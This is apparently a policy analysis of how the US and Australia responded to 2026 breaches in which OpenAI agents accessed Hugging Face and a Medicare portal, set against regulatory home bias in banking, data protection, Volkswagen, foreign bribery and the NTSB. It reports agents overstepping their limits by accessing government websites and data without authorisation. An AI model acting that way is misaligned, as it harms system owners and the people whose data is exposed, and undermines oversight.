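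At an Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, House Democrats responded to a series of breaches by several developers' models by promising investigations and new rules once they take control in January (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Their majority will let them issue subpoenas without Republican votes, which they could not do in 2026. Two Democrats and a Republican had also outlined a bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI to do AI research, and pay civil penalties for violations.

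One witness at the hearing came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had led the July letter to the White House four months earlier. The witness asked Congress to require companies to report serious incidents to federal regulators and to give independent evaluators the access they need.

### How Australia found out

Australia learned of its own breach because of the American one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its past training and testing runs and found the Medicare access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Most of what is known about the following weeks comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age used them to reconstruct the timeline.

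| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | An OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for public tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
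| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to notice the incident and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The 24-hour reporting deadline in Ortega's proposal would have cut at least 28 of the 92 days.

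Australia was responsible for the remaining nine days of delay. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and nobody saw it until staff made their daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon. They spent the next working days checking that the weakness was real. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute had to wait as long as the prime minister's office to be told, although they were the most likely to understand what the email meant.

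High-level contact with OpenAI did not get the Australian government told about the breach sooner. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman in September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by then, though Altman may not have known about it. Although Australia was the victim, OpenAI could still decide when the public found out, and once government staff learned of the breach, they worried that the company would announce it before the government was ready to.

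### What Australia could investigate

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September and complained to Altman directly. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the government set up a taskforce to investigate the incident, review AI-related cyber incidents more generally, and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Altman admitted that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* (Știrile ProTV), a Romanian report based on the BBC's coverage.

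OpenAI said it was giving the affected organisations technical information to support their investigations. It had also offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email. This help was useful but voluntary, and OpenAI chose what to send. Services Australia could test its own portal, and it confirmed the weakness within five days of the email. But it depended on OpenAI for any information about the agent, such as its instructions or its other targets.

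The rapid review was narrower than its publicity suggested. Its official title refers to the Australian government's arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident, and the most widely reported of its 18 recommendations concern reporting rules, information-sharing between agencies and the criminal law. A government can learn a lot from such a review about how its agencies receive reports and who is in charge, but much less about why an agent researching medical spending sought data it had no right to see. The government has withheld the report, including any view the reviewers reached on that question.

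Without published findings, even basic facts remain uncertain. HeadTopics reports that the agent accessed three government websites. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, lists Services Australia and three other systems, while Information Age reports at least five federal and state websites. The counts may cover different periods or use different definitions of access. HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no existing law, but the Associated Press found this unclear, according to Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026).

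The public learned more from a joint parliamentary committee on AI, which questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October after Altman declined to appear. An Australian parliamentary committee can summon people in Australia, but it has no practical way to make a chief executive travel from California. The Straits Times took Kwon's seniority as a sign that OpenAI was serious about repairing the relationship, but noted that Altman would have attracted far more attention.

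Kwon apologised and agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. He said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites and was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended, so other governments may soon have the same questions.

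These admissions were valuable, but the committee had no independent way to check them. Its inquiry covered AI policy as a whole, including copyright, and was not designed specifically to investigate the breach. Towards the end, one opposition member asked Kwon for a 60-second pitch on the benefits of AI. Kwon took no questions from the waiting journalists.

### Australia's planned law

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations and promised a new AI safety regulator. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic can decide for themselves whether to notify Australia of a breach. Both acknowledged this to parliament, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and said they would welcome a duty to report.

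Bot Mutiny quotes three of the recommendations, all of which leave the government room to do less than the headlines suggested. One is to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Another is to explore protections for developers who report promptly, similar to existing limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. The third is to consider changing the criminal law, possibly by creating an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

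The last idea addresses a problem that also exists in US law. Johnson explains that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, a person is criminally liable only if they intended to access a computer without authorisation. In many of the 2026 breaches, no human had asked the agent to break in. An offence of failing to prevent harm would let prosecutors ask what precautions the company took, without having to prove that anyone intended the breach. Hawley's bill would similarly target companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards.

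The planned Australian law would put six duties on developers. They would have to:

- keep their models secure during development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government quickly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish their safety frameworks
- keep up with changing standards

The regulator could fine companies that fail to comply, though the government has not said how much.

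None of these duties, as reported, clearly obliges a developer to hand over an agent's logs after an incident. A right to evaluate a model covers testing how it behaves now, but investigators need to know what it did in June. Arab 48 also describes the rules as applying to companies that want to operate advanced AI in Australia, whereas OpenAI was running the Medicare agent internally for its own purposes. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

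Australian cybersecurity agencies have suggested another way to get evidence. They want the country to let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models there, so that the government gains "access and influence", Information Age reports. Australian courts could more easily order a company to produce files from a data centre in Sydney than from one in Texas. But the data centre would also bring investment and jobs, which would give Australia some of the same reasons to be lenient as the developer's home government.

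The Australian government has mixed motives. It wants American AI companies to invest, but it has also quarrelled with OpenAI and Anthropic over whether they may train models on copyrighted Australian work. In an August survey by JWS Research, conducted before the breach became public, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity. Being tough on a foreign AI company is therefore probably good politics in Australia, which could affect how ministers there describe what OpenAI did.

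### The two responses compared

| | United States: Hugging Face | Australia: Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Congress, the FTC and California could all demand evidence; California served a subpoena | No compulsory demand reported; Altman declined to appear |
| Access to evidence | OpenAI's redacted report, plus whatever it gives California | The breached portal, plus whatever OpenAI chose to supply |
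| Speed | Hawley's letter 50 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach; California's subpoena after about ten weeks | Parliamentary hearing 26 days after OpenAI's email; recommendations after 61 days |
| Publication | Public hearings and OpenAI's own report | 18 recommendations and almost 100 pages of correspondence; review report withheld |

Australia's government moved faster, though it had less power. This was partly because Albanese could direct the relevant agencies himself and had told the country that the matter was serious. His reviewers also took on an easier job, because reviewing a government's own arrangements for incidents takes less time than getting documents from a large company and its lawyers, as Hawley and Bonta were trying to do.

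The Australians did establish clearly how OpenAI had treated them. Because they had received the email, they could show exactly when it arrived, where it went and how little urgency it conveyed. An affected state can always document this part of an incident without help from the developer or its home government. It is also the part most likely to embarrass a company into reporting sooner next time, and Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately.

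The United States does have the advantage in investigating the causes of a breach, because Bonta can demand internal records that Australia could only request. But a prosecutor gathers evidence to build a case, and if the company settles, much of that evidence may never become public. Australians might then learn less than they would have from a trial, even one that California lost.

The Australian executive and parliament also differed in what they released. Officials from Services Australia, the agency that had left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half, helped run the review, and its report stayed secret. The emails became public because a senator from outside the government asked for them. Congress could play the same role if it obtained the US administration's correspondence with OpenAI.

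### Does American inaction prove a conflict of interest?

The US federal government had the strongest powers over OpenAI but, as far as outsiders can tell, made little use of them to find out what happened at Hugging Face. Its many reasons to want OpenAI to succeed may have made it reluctant to find out, but a government without any conflict of interest might have behaved in much the same way.

One innocent explanation is that no American agency has the specific job of investigating AI incidents, although some members of Congress have proposed a board to do it. The review of new models is also voluntary, and prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. However, legal uncertainty didn't stop the administration from using export controls against Anthropic in an unprecedented way in June. At the December hearing, Republicans themselves complained that regulators made too little use of existing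 laws. Eric Burlison, a Republican congressman, pointed to the statutes on hacking, fraud and theft. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that urged Congress to rely on existing law, wanted the FTC to be more aggressive. He argued that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs, so the law could hold them to a standard of reasonable care. If he is right, officials could have used existing law to investigate even though they had no duty to, so the missing statute doesn't explain why nobody seems to have tried.

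A shortage of staff explains a shallow investigation more convincingly than it explains the lack of one. Shortly before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day, and using around 7,000 specialised chips, to search its own data for incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could not repeat that search, and Representative Obernolte's call for more resources suggests that the centre was already stretched. But it takes only a few lawyers to order a company to preserve its logs and answer questions, and California served its subpoena without a comparable specialist AI agency.

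The administration's general dislike of regulation fits the facts best. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI rules, and the September accord relied on companies to control themselves even after OpenAI's agents had turned up on federal websites. The administration would probably have left the Hugging Face breach to the two companies even if OpenAI had been worth very little. But this explanation overlaps with the conflict of interest. MeriTalk notes that many Republicans stress the need to stay competitive with China. If officials prefer light regulation because they want American developers to win, that preference is a result of the conflict of interest. It is a separate cause only if they would be just as relaxed about an industry with no strategic value. Most officials probably favour light regulation for both reasons and have never had to separate them.

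Other facts are hard to explain as simply protecting a home company. Hawley opened an inquiry even though he belongs to the president's party. California made the firmest demand of anyone, despite having a financial reason to be gentle with OpenAI, which has its headquarters there and brings the state jobs and tax payments. Bonta is an elected official who has made a point of resisting the Trump administration on AI, and his political reasons to act outweighed his state's financial reasons to be gentle. Under the model of candour, a government should be more willing to expose a failure when the harm falls at home. Hugging Face is American, so Washington should have found this an easy case to investigate.

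Australia is a rough control because it owns no part of OpenAI and has no national lead in AI to defend. Even so, its police opened no investigation, the company is not expected to face any penalty, and the report remains secret. Many people would have called the same result a cover-up if it had happened in the United States. Governments evidently also fail to punish or publish for other reasons, including weak laws and a wish to hide their own mistakes.

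The federal government's conflict of interest was real, but nobody has shown that it changed what the government did about Hugging Face. House Democrats could find direct evidence in 2027 if they subpoena the administration's files. A memo showing that officials considered an inquiry and dropped it to protect OpenAI's share sale would prove that the conflict mattered, while one showing that they rejected an inquiry for lack of legal authority would suggest that it didn't. Without such evidence, the best test would be whether the same officials are stricter when a foreign developer's agents do the same thing. There have been too few AI incidents for that comparison, but regulators of cars, banks and aircraft have dealt with both domestic and foreign firms for decades.

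## Do regulators favour home firms in other industries?

Regulators in several industries have gone easier on firms that matter to their own economy, although only one of the studies below comes close to an experiment. Comparing how two authorities with different stakes judge the same firm is more informative than comparing how one regulator treats home and foreign firms, because home and foreign firms usually differ in size, in what they did wrong and in how far they cooperated. In American banking, two such authorities judge the same bank on a set schedule.

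### Two examiners, one bank

An American bank can get its licence from the federal government or from a state. If a state licenses it, both that state's banking department and a federal agency supervise it. The agency is either the Federal Reserve, the central bank, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Examiners visit the bank, read its loan files and question its managers, then rate its condition from 1 (soundest) to 5. A poor rating makes deposit insurance more expensive and can block a merger.

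Banks have some choice of regulator, so comparing the ratings that different agencies give would not normally show which agency is stricter. If states gave better ratings, the reason might be that sound banks prefer state licences. After a 1994 law, however, state and federal examiners began taking turns at the same banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two from 1996 to 2010. Both used the same rating system, and a fixed schedule determined which of them examined a bank next. Some banks would happen to be in trouble in a federal year and others in a state year, but across many banks these chance differences should cancel out, leaving the effect of the examiner.

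Federal examiners were clearly tougher. According to the paper's abstract, they downgraded banks "almost twice as frequently". That is a little too high for the whole sample and too low for the Federal Reserve. The last column below assumes each side made about the same number of visits.

| Downgrades | Federal share | State share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks under the Federal Reserve and a state | 73% | 27% | 2.7 |
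| Banks under the FDIC and a state | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| All banks | 62% | 38% | 1.6 |
| All banks, downgrades to 3 or worse only | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |

Ratings seldom change, so these shares describe a minority of visits. After a first federal visit, a downgrade was about 7 percentage points more likely than an upgrade. After the state visit that followed, an upgrade was about 5 points more likely than a downgrade. The average bank's rating therefore worsened after federal visits and partly recovered after state visits. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest on the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

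In federal periods, banks also admitted to more bad loans, held more capital and reported lower profits. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so the extra strictness doesn't seem to have hurt borrowers much, at least in the short run.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' professional association, objected to an early draft. It argued that state and federal examiners coordinate closely and agree on the rating when they visit jointly, so the rating can't be attributed to either side (CSBS 2012). But if each side influences the other's ratings, the two sets should be more alike, and the measured difference would understate the real difference in attitude. The results also held when the authors excluded banks large enough to receive joint visits. Two of the four authors worked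 for Federal Reserve banks at the time, so they were employed by one of the parties being compared.

CSBS had a stronger argument when it said that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. But Agarwal and colleagues found that a bank was about 40% more likely to end up in severe distress if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners in the past, by one standard deviation more than average. States with lenient examiners also had more bank failures. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations and that the best number of bank failures isn't zero. CSBS also pointed out that the giant banks that needed rescuing in 2008 were under federal supervision, and that no federal agency had ever taken formal enforcement action against the largest of them. Federal examiners may be strict with a small bank in Ohio because its collapse would hardly matter in Washington,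 so their strictness there is weak evidence of how they treat a national champion.

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the states' leniency and found the most support for concern about the local economy. When a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap between federal and state ratings widened by about half, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by about a fifth. A shortage of resources also mattered, since states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard.

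The third explanation was corruption, including the "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. An early draft by Agarwal and colleagues listed capture by the industry among the causes, but the later version found no support for it. States whose examiners often moved to private finance were in fact stricter, perhaps because they employed better people. The study used crude measures of corruption, such as convictions of public officials and rankings of state ethics laws, so it can't rule out corruption everywhere. But it does show that a regulator can be systematically lenient without anyone taking a bribe or seeking a job, and rules on gifts and later employment would not remove that kind of leniency.

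State examiners were most lenient when banks were most likely to need correction. They were also about 30% more lenient, relative to federal examiners, towards banks one standard deviation larger than average. Big banks employ more people, pay higher fees to the state and are harder to understand, so any of the three explanations could account for this.

Before the rotation, federal examiners had taken part in every examination. Once they began alternating with state examiners, banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a lenient supervisor makes a strict one less effective when they share the work. They recommended that the euro area's joint bank supervision let more distant supervisors intervene in hard times and at large banks.

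### Ireland and the European Data Protection Board

Meta has its headquarters in California and runs its European business from Dublin. Ireland is not its home government, but the country depends on American technology companies for jobs and much of its corporate tax. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads any cross-border investigation of that company. For Meta and its messaging service WhatsApp, that authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

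The lead authority must send its draft decision to the other national authorities concerned. If one of them raises a reasoned objection and the lead authority does not accept it, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit. The board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it has not reached one within two months. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

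In December 2018 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) began to examine whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it proposed a fine of about €30–50 million, according to BIIA's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes*. Eight other authorities objected. The DPC's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021) records that the European Data Protection Board instructed it to reassess and increase the fine. The DPC then set the fine at €225 million, between 4.5 and 7.5 times its original figure. The board took eight weeks over this, while the DPC had taken two years to produce a draft.

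The DPC found that Meta had unlawfully sent European Facebook users' data to the United States, where American law did not protect it well enough, and proposed ordering the company to stop. It proposed no fine, but the Austrian, French, German and Spanish authorities wanted one. In April 2023 the board told the DPC to impose a fine, starting its calculation at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. The DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine up to then (EDPB, *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook*, 2023).

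Ireland had a serious defence for not fining Meta, set out in the EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023* (2023). The DPC thought stopping the transfers would hurt Meta so much that a fine would add no meaningful deterrent. It also considered a fine disproportionate, because Meta had acted in good faith under a legal mechanism whose problems only became clear after a complicated court case. The objecting authorities, including Austria's and Spain's, replied that an order to stop the transfers would prevent future violations but leave past ones unpunished. These authorities had less to lose from being strict, because Meta ran its European business from Ireland.

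Nobody disputed Ireland's finding that Meta had broken the law, and several of the other authorities praised its analysis. If the DPC protected Meta, it did so only in setting the penalty. Short-term financial interest can't explain the leniency, since the fines the DPC collects go to the Irish treasury. A wish to keep foreign investors would explain it, but so would caution, because the DPC is a modest public body facing companies that challenge it at every step. Meta went to court within two weeks of the inquiry's opening, and the judges took eight months to dismiss the case.

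These two cases also overstate the bias, because the board only sees drafts that somebody has objected to. Insurance Journal's *Facebook’s WhatsApp to Appeal Ireland’s €225 Million Data Privacy Fine* (2021) notes that other regulators had long criticised Ireland for being slow and fining too little. But in the summer of 2021 Luxembourg, a much smaller country that hosts Amazon's European headquarters, fined Amazon €746 million, as The Stack reports. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other authority objected to the draft. The DPC may have become stricter because it knew that its colleagues could overrule it, so the board may also influence cases that are never referred to it.

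The extent of the European Data Protection Board's powers is still in dispute. In January 2025 the EU's General Court held that the board can order Ireland to widen an investigation as well as to raise a fine. The power to widen an investigation matters more for finding causes, because a narrow inquiry can miss them. But in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed WhatsApp to challenge the board directly. The case has gone back to the General Court, which must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the rules as the board said.

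The EU has tried to reduce the number of late disputes. A regulation adopted in 2025, which will apply from 2027, generally gives lead authorities 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to a year more for complex cases. Lead authorities will still gather the evidence, but they must share a summary of the main issues early, so that other countries can object to the scope of an inquiry before the lead authority has spent two years on it.

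### Volkswagen

Ireland investigated and then disagreed with its neighbours about the punishment, whereas Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) never found the problem at Volkswagen. The company had fitted about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised an official laboratory test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The KBA, part of Germany's transport ministry, had approved many of the models for sale across Europe.

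In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with equipment to measure their emissions. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the US limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Volkswagen told American regulators that the cause was a technical fault and recalled the cars to fix it. California's Air Resources Board then retested them and found they still polluted too much. The board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained why, and in September 2015 the company admitted cheating on emissions tests.

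The KBA had some excuse, because European law required only a laboratory test at the time, the software was designed to fool that test, and American regulators had also approved the cars for years. But the European Commission's scientists had reported by 2011 that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry found in 2017 that no national authority had followed this up by searching for illegal software. Carmakers were large employers in several member states. The state of Lower Saxony also holds 20% of Volkswagen's voting shares and has seats on its supervisory board. The state's premier, Stephan Weil, later admitted to sending the company a draft of his speech about the scandal so that it could check the facts.

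The Fiat case that followed is better evidence of favouritism. In 2016 Germany's KBA, which was by then testing cars on the road, reported that the pollution controls in some Fiat models switched off after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test. The Italian authorities, which had approved the cars, insisted that nothing was wrong. The European Commission tried to mediate, then began legal proceedings against Italy. The KBA was able to find suspicious software when the manufacturer was Italian, although public anger over Volkswagen had given it a strong reason to look.

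### Foreign bribery

When a company bribes a foreign official to win a contract, its home country gains jobs at the expense of the public in the other country. In the model of candour, nearly all the harm falls abroad, so the home government has little reason to investigate. The OECD's 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention addresses this in Article 5, which says that investigations and prosecutions must not be influenced by "considerations of national economic interest", the possible effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the people or companies involved.

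The best-known test came in the United Kingdom, where the Serious Fraud Office was investigating whether BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer, had bribed Saudi officials to win huge aircraft contracts. The office dropped the inquiry in December 2006, while investigators were trying to obtain Swiss bank records. Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism and to abandon talks on buying more aircraft. The attorney general told parliament that the decision was based on national security and that commercial interests had carried no weight.

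That explanation may well have been true, but Article 5 does not mention national security, and a government that wanted to protect an arms contract would have given the same one. Outsiders could not check how credible or serious the threat was. The High Court ruled in 2008 that the decision was unlawful because the office had given in to a threat, but the House of Lords overturned that ruling within months.

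The convention relies on its signatories to review one another, through the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, rather than on a court. Officials from two other countries lead each review, question ministries and prosecutors, and publish a report that the country under review can't veto. After the BAE decision, the group sent a special mission to Britain. In 2008 it criticised Britain's failure to modernise its bribery law, and warned that foreign partners and development banks might check British companies more closely. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. Peer review helped to change the law, but it did not establish what had happened in the BAE case, because the reviewers could not reopen the inquiry.

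American prosecutors opened their own investigation in 2007, and in 2010 BAE pleaded guilty to making false statements to the US government and paid $400 million. In Britain, BAE paid £30 million over a radar sale to Tanzania and nothing over Saudi Arabia.

Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) found in *The Long Arm of the Law* that a country became much more likely to enforce its own law against foreign bribery once the United States had used American law against that country's companies. The candour model would predict this, since a government gains little by ignoring a scandal that someone else is about to expose. American investigators may also have supplied evidence that local prosecutors lacked. But a country with many large exporters is more likely both to attract American attention and to have cases of its own, and an observational study can't entirely separate that from the effect of American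 enforcement.

Home authorities sometimes act before foreign ones. Prosecutors in Munich raided the offices of Siemens, one of Germany's biggest employers, in November 2006, and their evidence supported the American case that followed. A justice minister could give those prosecutors instructions, much as the KBA, Germany's vehicle regulator, answers to the transport minister. Legal independence therefore doesn't explain why the prosecutors acted and the KBA did not.

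### Are regulators harder on foreign firms?

A regulator might treat home firms normally and foreign firms unusually harshly. Most of the evidence for this comes from American enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which bans bribing foreign officials. In 2011, foreign companies were 41% of the companies American authorities investigated but paid 72% of the penalties, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Extraterritorial Reach of the FCPA* (2012). If both figures cover the same cases, the average foreign company paid about 3.7 times as much as the average American one. Foreign companies had also received nine of the ten largest penalties up to then. Brewster (2020) later put the number at seven.

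The pattern extends beyond bribery. Brandon Garrett's *Globalized Corporate Prosecutions* (2011) found that foreign companies convicted in American federal prosecutions typically paid larger fines than domestic ones. Many of the foreign cases involved price-fixing, bribery or ships dumping waste at sea.

There are several explanations for this besides bias:

- The foreign companies are bigger. The FCPA covers any American business, however small, but it mostly reaches foreign companies that sell shares in the United States, and these tend to be multinationals.
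- Prosecutors choose bigger cases. Gathering evidence abroad is slow and expensive, so they have reason to leave small foreign cases alone.
- The bribes were larger. Siemens paid $800 million to American authorities in 2008, but it had spent more than a billion dollars on bribes.
- American companies know the system. They are more likely to report themselves and cooperate early, which earns them a discount.
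- Other governments did too little. A company whose own country has already punished it can ask American prosecutors to take that into account.

None of these explanations excludes bias, and raw totals can't show how much of the gap each one explains. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare companies that paid similar bribes, gained similar profits and cooperated to a similar degree. Many French politicians have already concluded that American enforcement is biased. Alstom, a French engineering company, agreed in 2014 to pay $772 million in penalties for bribery while the American company General Electric was buying most of its business. A 2019 report for the French prime minister described American law as a weapon in an economic war.

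American regulators have also been severe with their own companies. In 2023 Cummins, an engine maker from Indiana, agreed to pay $1.675 billion over software that cheated emissions tests. This was the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act. It exceeded Volkswagen's, although Volkswagen paid billions more in criminal fines and compensation. *Is E.U. Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (2018), by Anu Bradford, Robert Jackson and Jonathon Zytnick, examined more than 5,000 mergers and found no sign that the European Commission was more likely to challenge foreign buyers and, if anything, that it challenged them less often.

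Brewster argues that the United States became stricter with its own companies and with foreign ones at the same time because enforcing the law only at home would have put American exporters at a disadvantage. The OECD convention made bribery illegal for their rivals as well, so prosecutors could pursue both without harming the national economy. On this view, large penalties on foreign companies helped make domestic enforcement politically possible. A government might likewise be more willing to expose its own AI developers to investigation if it expected their foreign competitors to face the same.

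This arrangement is fragile. In February 2025 President Trump paused the opening of new FCPA cases, arguing that the law was damaging American competitiveness and therefore national security. When enforcement resumed in June, new guidelines required prosecutors to consider whether identifiable American companies had lost business because of a bribe. Article 5 forbids a very similar consideration, but the working group can do little beyond objecting.

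### Do these findings apply to AI?

Most of these cases concern enforcement or routine supervision, not safety investigations. Ireland's findings about Meta satisfied even the authorities that objected to the lack of a fine, so a home government might also describe an AI incident accurately as long as no penalty depended on it. The bank ratings are less encouraging. Like an investigator's findings, they are judgements about what is wrong with an institution, and they differed most where the examiner had the most discretion. Deciding whether an agent escaped because of the model, the test environment or careless management takes at least as much discretion as rating a bank's managers.

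The German and British failures came before an investigator's accuracy could matter, because the KBA did not investigate and the Serious Fraud Office stopped its investigation. The US federal government's response to the Hugging Face breach resembles these failures more than it resembles a biased report, since it is unclear whether the executive branch ever opened a safety investigation.

Outsiders corrected the home authority, or at least exposed the problem, because they could get evidence without its help or had the power to overrule it. With AI, foreign governments and researchers often have neither independent access to evidence nor the power to overrule the home authority.

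| Case | What the outsiders had | How it compares with AI |
|---|---|---|
| American banks | A legal right to examine the same bank in turn | No foreign government has a routine right to inspect an American developer |
| Meta and WhatsApp | The lead authority's draft, and power to change it | Nobody can overrule a US investigation of a US developer |
| Volkswagen | Cars that anyone could buy and drive | Researchers can test a released model, but not an internal agent |
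| BAE | Jurisdiction over BAE through its business in America | A market state has leverage only if the developer needs its customers |

Volkswagen's cars also kept polluting, so the engineers could measure the fault repeatedly. By contrast, an AI agent that broke into a website in June may never do so again, and the company may have replaced the model before anyone investigates.

Agarwal and colleagues could detect a moderate bias because they had 15 years of ratings from a large part of the American banking industry. A country with two or three frontier developers and a handful of serious incidents will not produce enough cases for a similar test, so its government could be biased for years without anybody being able to prove it. With so few developers, each one also matters more to the national economy than a typical state bank does to its state's economy. If the link between size and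 leniency also holds for AI, developers would probably be treated more leniently than those banks were.

National security makes the comparison harder still. State bank examiners worried about local jobs, but small banks had no role in national defence. BAE is closer to a frontier developer. It made weapons that the government wanted to sell and its own forces relied on, and security was the stated reason for ending the inquiry. A government could give the same reason for ending an investigation into an incident that revealed what its most capable model can do, and it might be right. Security concerns can also make a government harsher, as the export controls on Anthropic showed. The modest and fairly predictable leniency in the bank study is therefore probably a poor guide to how much a government would favour its own AI developers, or whether it would favour them at all.

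In the Volkswagen and BAE cases, the pressure on a reluctant home government came largely from the United States, because the companies needed access to its market and its prosecutors were willing to use that leverage. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the United States is the home government. The European Union has a large enough market to take over some of that role, but it would be investigating companies whose staff, computers and records are mostly in the United States.

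## Can an investigator inside the home government be made independent?

No foreign government can overrule an American investigation of an American developer, so a lot depends on whether Congress can create an investigator that the president and his cabinet don't control. The law can specify who appoints and removes the investigators, who sets their budget, who chooses their cases, whether they can compel evidence, when they must withdraw from a case, how separate they are from the regulator, and who decides what they publish. These rules give an investigator formal independence, but its actual independence, meaning how freely it works in practice, can be much greater or smaller.

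### The National Transportation Safety Board

The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It opened in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA wrote the safety rules, certified aircraft and had a legal duty to promote aviation.

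In June 1972 the cargo door of an American-built DC-10 blew open near Windsor, Ontario. The pilots landed safely, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door. The FAA could have ordered them, but it settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew open on another DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed all 346 people on board. The NTSB had found the weakness in time, but the FAA, which also promoted the industry, had been too lenient with an American manufacturer.

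Congress made the NTSB a fully separate agency from April 1975. It reasoned that an accident inquiry may have to criticise the officials who wrote or enforced the rules, so the investigators should not belong to any other part of the government. Separation alone would not have fixed the DC-10's door, because the board still can only recommend changes, not order them. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department. Because the board can't impose rules, it doesn't have to judge its own when it investigates an accident.

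The president appoints the board's five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. Their terms end in different years, so a new president would normally fill about one seat a year and would not have appointed a majority until the third year. Under the statute, he can remove a member early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

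The NTSB sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no other official may insist on approving it first. This prevents officials from quietly cutting the request, but it doesn't guarantee the money. The Chemical Safety Board, which Congress modelled on the NTSB in 1990, did not start work until 1998, largely for lack of funds. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed abolishing it, but Congress kept funding it. A president can also weaken an independent board by leaving its seats empty. The Chemical Safety Board had only one member for much of 2020 and 2021, and unfinished investigations piled up.

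The law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. The board therefore doesn't have to justify looking into a particular manufacturer, and a minister can't block a case from being opened, because the board has no choice about opening it. It can subpoena witnesses and records and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Its members vote on the cause in a public meeting, and the board publishes much of the underlying evidence. As with the Chemical Safety Board, nobody may use its report in a lawsuit for damages.

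These rules seem to work even when the federal government is under investigation. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the NTSB put most of the blame on the FAA, which had allowed a helicopter route to run too close to a runway approach.

### When the manufacturer helps to investigate

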